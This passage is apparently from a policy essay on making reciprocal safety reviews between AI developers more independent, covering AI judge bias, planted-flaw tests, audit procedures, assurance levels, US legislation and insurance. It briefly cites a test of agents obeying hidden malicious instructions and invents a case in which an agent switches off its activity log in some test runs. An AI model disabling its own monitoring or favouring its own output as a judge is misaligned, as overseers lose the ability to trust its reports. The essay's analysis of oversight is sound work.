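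Hidden repeats are useful because even an unbiased reviewer is inconsistent. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, used GPT-4o-mini as a judge. When the researchers ran the judge again on 388 cases, it repeated its first verdict in only 90.2% of them. A difference of a few points between two reviewers may therefore reflect this inconsistency rather than bias. People are harder to test this way, since a team that spent months on a safety case will remember it. A second team could repeat the review instead, as with the back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat, but then some of the disagreement would come from differences between the teams.

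The organiser can also use a repeat review to test for favouritism by changing the company name on the case. The same reviewers might be gentler when they think it comes from a company that will review them next year. Changing the name would probably work for a written argument with the product names removed. It would be much harder if reviewers had access to the model itself, because a model's answers sometimes reveal who made it.

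A standards body could test whether reviewers are more lenient when they know the company they are reviewing will later review them. It would choose at random which reviewers will face a return review, and tell them before they start. But rivals in a small industry will expect to meet again regardless of the assignment. The experiment could then find no difference between the two groups, even if fear of a later review made both lenient.

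Incidents are the most convincing benchmark, but also the slowest. Suppose 2% of the models that a strict reviewer passes cause a serious incident within a year, compared with 4% for a lenient reviewer. Each reviewer would have to pass about 1,140 models to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison also leaves out models that failed review, because they aren't released and nobody learns whether the reviewer was too harsh. A single incident can still be informative if investigators go back to the earlier review and find that the reviewer saw the problem but left it out.

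### Planting flaws

A planted flaw gives the organiser a known answer to check the review against. In a safety case, the flaw could be a test result that doesn't match the underlying data, a missing condition, or a conclusion that goes further than its evidence. The organiser should settle how serious each flaw is before the review starts, so that the test also detects a reviewer who reports the flaw but calls it minor. Someone also has to record the planted flaws and remove them before anyone uses the case to decide on a release.

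Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper, usually with four errors per copy to keep the number realistic. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant, and included reversed signs in equations, percentages that added up to more than 100, and false accounts of what a cited paper had found. Twelve AI systems then reviewed the copies.

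The best system found 70.6% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. None of these systems faced a review in return, so reviewers can differ by almost 50 points through ability alone, and a peer that finds fewer flaws than an outsider is not necessarily lenient.

Zubeldia and colleagues also had every system review a clean copy of each paper. This matters because a reviewer that objects to everything will catch every planted flaw. Most systems raised false alarms less than 10% of the time.

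Now take an invented test in which peers report 6 of 20 planted flaws and outsiders report 12 of a similar 20. The rates are 30% and 60%, so the gap is 30 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20) = 0.15

or 15 points. The 95% confidence interval is 30 ± 29.4, so the true gap could be anything from about 1 point to 59. This approximation is also a bit too confident for such small numbers. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for them, gives a p-value of 0.11. This means that if peers and outsiders were equally good at reporting flaws, a gap at least this large would still appear about 11% of the time.

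The test was too small from the start. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, 20 flaws per group give slightly less than an even chance of a statistically significant result. The usual formula for an 80% chance is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 42

where 0.45 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the gap at 80%. Each group therefore needs about 42 flaws. Smaller gaps need far more, and telling 50% from 60% takes about 390 per group.

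Testing both groups on the same flaws can make a difference between them easier to detect. If peers caught 6 of 20 flaws and outsiders caught 12 of the same 20, the p-value would depend on the overlap. It would be 0.03 if the outsiders caught all 6 flaws that the peers caught. It would be 0.15 if they caught only 3 of those 6, because the peers would then have caught 3 flaws that the outsiders missed.

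However, flaws in the same case are not independent tests, because one careless team could miss most of them. If each case contains six flaws and results within a case have a correlation of 0.2, the required number doubles from 42 to 84 flaws, or 14 cases. At four person-months per review, each group would need 56 person-months. Three large companies could easily pay for this work, though they might struggle to find enough qualified outsiders.

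Even a large test would not show whether reviewers missed the flaws or decided not to report them. The organiser could ask reviewers to file a private list of every flaw as they find it. If they listed 11 flaws and published 6, they withheld 5. However, reviewers who knew about the comparison could keep flaws off the private list too. A better test would give the same team similar flaws in work from two companies, only one of which will later review that team's work. Using the same team would largely cancel out differences in skill.

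### When AI models do the reviewing

AI models already do much of the scoring in safety tests. For example, a Claude model scored both companies' models in Anthropic's half of the 2025 exercise. AI judges can produce thousands of verdicts, so researchers can measure their biases far more precisely than the biases of five companies. The main concern is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output or that of related models.

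In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The same models then ranked all the answers without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did, where the largest possible difference is seven places. All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol).

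Comparing a judge's ranking of its own answers with other judges' rankings of the same answers changes only the judge. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the other judges also thought its answers were the best. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its weak answers above the competition only 30.2% of the time, yet still placed them 0.73 places higher than the other judges did. The other judges' rankings may also be wrong, since Ansari and colleagues had not finished checking the rankings against doctors' opinions.

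Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found the same problem using an equation almost identical to the social relations model. They tested four older families of open models, and judges rated answers from other models in their own family but never their own answers. When they compared how a judge treated its own family with how it treated the others, Qwen looked heavily biased, at 16 percentage points, because its answers were better, while Yi looked unbiased. When they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi had the same bias of 7.6 points. The average across all four families was 6.7 points.

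People also judged 400 of the comparisons, as a benchmark from outside the group of models. The bias remained after their verdicts were taken into account. But human judgement is a noisy benchmark too, because the two people whose answers were used agreed on only 266 of the 400.

The effect has mostly been smaller in tests of safety. In *INFUSE*, GPT-4o-mini was more lenient toward GPT agents than toward others, by 2.4 percentage points relative to judges from two other companies. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents act safely, replaced each judge from the same company as the model under test. The share of behaviour rated safe changed by at most 2 points, which could have been chance. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found modest leniency toward related models. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the Claude judge was slightly stricter with its own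 model.

A judge that is lenient towards every model can appear to favour its own. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety in chatbots, found that a Gemini judge scored Gemini's replies 0.99 points higher than the GPT and Claude judges did. But it also scored all replies about 0.7 points higher than they did, which leaves roughly 0.3 points of self-preference. The difference in leniency may be more dangerous than the self-preference. The Gemini judge flagged a failure in 9.7% of the conversation turns that involved a crisis, compared with 30.8% for the Claude judge.

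Some researchers think that much of the reported self-preference is measurement error. A judge that can't answer a hard question may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and may then pick its own wrong answer more or less at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge often chose the other model's answer about as readily as its own. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined were no longer statistically significant, though most of the models were older and the bias did not disappear completely.

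Hiding the author's name does little to reduce the self-preference that Ansari and colleagues found. When they put the real names on the answers to 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges therefore favoured their own work even without names, probably because its style or way of reasoning was familiar. Results from Awuni and colleagues support this explanation. Judges preferred text that they found easier to predict, and controlling for that predictability reduced the family preference by 61%.

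Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by having ten models each pick 20 ideas for a story from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored each other's selections on a seven-point scale. When selections were unlabelled, self-preference vanished after the researchers controlled for quality and the judges' severity and excluded two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings. But labelling a selection as "your own" instead of another model's raised its scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points, whether or not the label was true.

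Hiding the author is worth doing because it prevents bias from author labels, but a judge can still favour a familiar style. Nobody has measured whether the Claude judge that Bowman and colleagues used in 2025 favoured Claude models in this way. If it did, its scores probably understated how good OpenAI's o3 was compared with the Claude models.

Self-preference of this kind makes a reviewer's own models look better and its rivals' look worse, which is the opposite of leniency toward a rival. The two biases could partly cancel out in a peer review that relied on an AI judge, so the scores might look fair. A judge from a company that is neither reviewer nor target would remove most of the self-preference and make any leniency easier to see. The new judge will have its own level of strictness, so it should score every model in the comparison.

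## How a reciprocal arrangement can be audited and made more independent

Planted flaws and repeat reviews can reveal that a group of reviewers is too lenient, but finding out how the leniency arose requires going through the records of individual reviews. Suppose that four developers, A to D, have completed 12 reviews of each other's models and safety cases over two years, and have agreed to let an outside auditor assess how the scheme's reviewing was done, without assessing the models themselves.

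The auditor shouldn't belong to the scheme or hope to win work from its members. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, requires an outside body to confirm that assessors of life-critical systems are independent, according to Koopman.

The audit could take five steps:

1. List every review that began, including any that the companies abandoned or never published. The auditor asks both companies separately and compares their answers with account records, because a reviewer needs an account to test a model.
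2. Choose which reviews to examine. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that overseers check a mix of random cases, high-stakes cases and cases that drew credible complaints. With only 12 reviews, the auditor could examine them all.
3. Trace each finding from the raw test results through every draft to the published report, and ask for the reason behind each change.
4. Have an independent team repeat some of the tests.
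5. Let the companies correct factual errors, then publish the conclusions with their replies.

| Record | What the auditor checks | What would count against the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed whom, and when | Which reviews are missing from the public list, and which pairs are reciprocal | Unfavourable reviews stopped early or stayed unpublished |
| Who chose the reviewer | Which candidates the developer turned down | Developers dropped reviewers after harsh reports |
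| Agreed scope | How the first proposal differs from the signed agreement and the tests actually run | The reviewed company removed areas where it knew it was weak |
| Drafts and comments | Which findings vanished or became milder, and why | Findings changed without new evidence |
| Redactions | Whether the hidden text fits a category agreed in advance | Redactions hid bad results, or the report didn't flag that they mattered |
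| Disputes | Who decided them and on what evidence | The reviewed company usually won without showing that the reviewer was wrong |
| Financial and personal ties | Shares, supply contracts, past employers and job offers | Reviewers hid ties, or wrote gentler reports where ties were closest |

Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation. For example, a reviewer may have narrowed the scope because two testers fell ill. Before opening the files, the auditor should therefore decide which reasons for deleting a finding are acceptable.

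The scheme also has to create the records an auditor needs. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to file a plan before testing that states the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need, and to explain any later change. Without such a plan, the auditor can't tell whether the reviewer dropped a difficult test. The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026 would have barred each company from keeping the other's data, but a neutral custodian could store the test results for the auditor.

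### A finding that disappears

In this invented example, developer B reviews the system that developer A uses to monitor its AI agents. An agent switches off its activity log in nine of B's 60 test runs (15%). B calls this a serious weakness in its draft of 3 March, but says in the report it publishes on 28 March that it found no serious weaknesses in the monitoring.

The auditor learns from the correspondence that A objected on 10 March that B had tested an old configuration. B then ran the new configuration ten times, saw no failures and deleted the finding. Ten clean runs are weak evidence that the problem was fixed. If the agent still switched off its log in 15% of runs, ten runs would show no failures about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). B would have needed 19 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

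The auditor asks an independent team to run the new configuration 60 times. If the agent switches off its log in eight of those runs, B removed a correct finding on weak evidence and should correct its report. If the agent never switches it off, the true rate is probably below 5%, and A's new configuration seems to have fixed the problem. B should still have reported the original failure and the fix, because A may have relied on the faulty monitoring for months.

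A might instead have asked B to remove the finding because the details would help an attacker. B could then have left out the method but still reported a serious weakness, since deleting the whole finding would protect A's reputation more than its security.

A was due to review B in June, which gives B a motive, but B may simply have been careless. The auditor therefore looks at all 12 reviews. Suppose that drafts of the six reciprocal reviews contained 20 findings in total, of which seven were deleted without an acceptable reason, and that drafts of the six one-way reviews also contained 20, of which two were deleted without one. A gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in eight even if reciprocity made no difference. The auditor could criticise all nine deletions but couldn't yet attribute the gap to fear of a return review.

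Reviewers who know that an auditor will read their drafts may settle awkward findings by phone instead of in writing. If test results are stored automatically, the auditor can still find failures that no draft mentions. Storage doesn't help if the reviewers never ran the relevant test, so the auditor also needs repeat reviews by people who choose their own tests.

### Changing who reviews whom, and who pays

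If a neutral body assigns reviewers, a developer can't pick a lenient reviewer or drop a harsh one. Kalkar and colleagues propose a committee whose members serve fixed terms and recuse themselves when they have a conflict of interest. A company could object that a reviewer had a documented conflict or lacked the necessary skills, but it couldn't choose a replacement. The body that approves reviewers would not carry out reviews. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would break this rule if it both certified auditors and tested models.

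Neutral assignment takes time and may select a reviewer who knows the model less well. It also achieves little in a scheme with three developers, because each company has only two possible peer reviewers. The committee would need outside evaluators on its list to have a real choice.

In a one-way chain, A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A, so no company reviews its own reviewer. This removes the threat of a direct return review, and the chance of one becomes zero in the earlier model of a reviewer's choice. However, B could still publish its own tests of A's public models, and all three companies would still share an interest in the industry's reputation.

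With three companies, the arrangement has to be permanent to work. They can form only two chains, one the reverse of the other, so switching between them would make each company review its former reviewer. Five companies could rotate without this problem. A could review B one year and C the next, while only D and E ever reviewed A, and the others could follow the same pattern.

In a chain of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, either Google would also review Anthropic or Anthropic would review Google, so their financial ties would create a conflict in any order. At least one outside reviewer would have to replace a developer in the chain.

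A common fund removes an evaluator's dependence on fees from the company under review. Tech Policy Press published a proposal in 2025 for leading developers to contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each. An independent non-profit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay assessors. The fund could also buy the computing time that evaluators such as METR now get free from developers.

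These companies can afford to pay, but a voluntary fund lasts only as long as they keep paying. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta for further money. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes developers pay in advance. They also want evaluators to be paid for completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

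A central fund for paying reviewers does little to reduce fear of retaliation between developers that review each other for free. The Gujarat experiment also tested central payment only in combination with other changes.

Cooling-off periods deal with job prospects and old loyalties. A reviewer might have to wait a year before joining a company they had reviewed, and a former employee might have to wait before reviewing it. These waits shrink the pool of available experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that where a long wait would exclude too many people, recent employees could do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

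A hiring agreement between two developers could carry antitrust risk. In 2010, the US Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other technology companies over agreements not to recruit each other's staff. A promise by each reviewer to a neutral body would probably carry less risk.

### Publication, staff and back-checks

A reviewer's right to publish stops the reviewed company from suppressing a bad result. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer see the report first and redact narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would control everything else and state whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would also put the developer's objections on record, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

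A peer review scheme needs a duty to publish, because a rival that fears retaliation may be happy not to publish its review. The companies could register each review before it starts and commit to releasing the result by a fixed date. "We could not assess this" should be an acceptable result, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, so that a company can't earn a pass by withholding evidence. These commitments require legal work and carry some risk of leaks, and a nervous developer may show its reviewer less.

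Protected contact with staff reduces a company's control over whom the reviewer meets. Reviewers would choose which employees to interview, managers would stay out of the room, and the company would promise not to punish honest answers. The proposal in Tech Policy Press adds a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. Engineers at the reviewed company can't speak freely to a competitor without giving away trade secrets, so a neutral interviewer would have to question them and pass on only what is relevant to the safety review. The interviewer might misjudge what is relevant, and would still learn some of the secrets.

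Back-checks make silence riskier for every reviewer, including one who has no financial conflict. In the earlier example with a 90% chance of a return review, reporting became the better choice once the flaw had more than about a 19% chance of surfacing. Suppose that chance is only 10% without back-checks, and that the scheme repeats 20% of its reviews at random, with a 60% chance of catching the flaw each time. The chance that the flaw surfaces rises to

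1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.208

or about 21%, which is just enough. If the excuse of having missed the flaw halves the damage to the reviewer's reputation, the scheme has to repeat about half of its reviews. Stored test results weaken that excuse, so good records reduce the number of repeats needed. At an assumed $1 million per review, repeating 20% of 12 reviews costs $2.4 million on average and repeating half costs $6 million.

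Funding for repeat evaluations needs protection from companies that the results might embarrass. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping a separate reserve for this work, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto. The second team would also need the same access as the first, which a developer may well resist giving.

### AEF-1 and the assurance levels

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders include METR and SecureBio, has written a standard called AEF-1 for outside evaluations. Adan and colleagues say evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model, enough time and computing power, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

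Brundage and colleagues report that AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. People should not help evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. SecureBio, which follows the standard, does not let developers redact unfavourable findings and states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. This may be hard to enforce with Anthropic, which has to approve SecureBio's latest review.

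A peer scheme would need stricter disclosure. When B reviews A, B would have to declare as a conflict that A will later review B. The conflict rules would also need to cover indirect shareholdings. A Google employee who owns Google shares has only an indirect stake in Anthropic, through Google's stake, so a rule about direct ownership wouldn't keep that person off a review of Claude.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues also proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves. Their cost estimates are very rough.

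| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; API access and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, extensive documents and staff interviews | Sloppy safety work; selective use of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
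| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independently chosen teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

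Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic reached AAL-1 at most, because each company tested the other's models without examining its internal practices.

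The levels describe audits of developers, but an auditor of a peer-review scheme faces the same limits. If it sees only the files that A and B hand over, it can catch careless reviewing but may miss a private agreement to trade favours. It is unlikely to catch such an agreement without stored test results that neither company can alter and confidential interviews with the reviewers.

### Who appoints reviewers under American measures

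American legislation has focused on outside reviewers, often called independent verification organisations, rather than on peer review between developers. The table shows the state of this legislation in October 2026 and is based mainly on the summary by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status | Must developers have a review? | Who approves reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Yes, every six months for very large frontier developers | The US Department of Commerce would license them |
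| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency designates them |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | No general duty listed | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | No approving body named; auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" |
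| White House Accord | Voluntary agreement, signed in September 2026 | Only as a voluntary promise | No licensing system reported |

Accounts of SB 813 differ. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but that it failed. Kalkar and colleagues, writing in November 2026, list SB 813 as enacted and describe a different system, in which the Government Operations Agency designates reviewers. The AI Frontiers essay may describe an earlier version of the bill.

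California will approve reviewers without requiring developers to use them. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor but doesn't designate a body to approve auditors. The FRONTIER Act would provide for both approval and mandatory audits. AB 1405 adds a public register, which should make auditors easier to trace, though registration alone doesn't show that they do good work.

These measures largely let the developer choose its auditor. Illinois developers will hire their own auditors, and AI Frontiers expects developers under the FRONTIER Act to select and pay their verifiers too. A "financially independent" auditor can therefore still take the developer's money, although the term might rule out owning shares in the developer or relying heavily on one client. It is unclear whether a rival developer could qualify. A bill in Ohio would require licensed verifiers to be independent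 of the AI industry, which would presumably exclude rivals.

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues see it as an endorsement of self-regulation, in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators, and worry that it will lower the standing of independent verification. Its one advantage over the state laws is that the companies agreed to it together, but a company that ignores it faces mainly embarrassment.

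### Licensed verifiers or insurers

AI Frontiers objects that licensed verifiers will compete for developers' business, which gives them a reason to be lenient. If one verifier fails 20% of models and another fails 5%, a developer with a doubtful model has a reason to hire the second. Kalkar and colleagues point to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings on their own securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

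The alternative in AI Frontiers is to make developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment. Suppose a policy pays $1 billion after a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The insurer will pay an average of $10 million a year. If a lenient assessor puts the chance at 0.2% and the insurer therefore charges $2 million a year, the insurer will lose an average of $8 million a year, which gives it a good reason to find a stricter assessor.

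But that loss may not come for a long time. With a 1% yearly chance of disaster, the insurer has about a 90% chance of paying nothing for ten years. Meanwhile, its low price draws customers away from more careful insurers, so insurers can also compete by being lenient. And if the policy pays at most $1 billion, a disaster that causes $100 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that causes $1 billion.

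The proposal in Tech Policy Press expects insurance to help eventually, through lower premiums for developers that pass credible assessments. But it warns that AI risks may be global and systemic, while car accidents are more local. It also calls for clear liability laws, since insurers have little reason to worry about harm that nobody has to pay for.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that insurers can't easily cover catastrophic AI risks without trusted outside assessments, which licensed verifiers would supply. They also expect the FRONTIER Act to build expertise outside the AI companies. Neither is neutral, since Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit that turned the idea of licensed verification into model legislation, and Hadfield developed an early version of it. Their argument about information is still strong, because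 an insurer that can't reliably judge a model would have to guess the price or refuse to cover it.

Kalkar and colleagues address the objection about who pays, which the previous argument leaves unanswered. They would keep licensed verifiers but have a compulsory fund choose and pay them. Verifiers would then no longer compete for developers' favour, and this change wouldn't have to wait for insurers to learn from disasters. The proposal depends on a legislature creating the fund and on the fund's managers staying independent of the companies that finance it.

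Insurers could also hire the verifiers. Brundage and colleagues think this option deserves attention, though they found little evidence on how well such payment models work. A verifier would then have less reason to please the developer. But the developer would still choose its insurer, and might look for one that hires lenient verifiers. A law could make that harder by requiring all insurers to share the largest losses, as American nuclear operators already do. Each insurer would then have a reason to object when another accepted a weak assessment.
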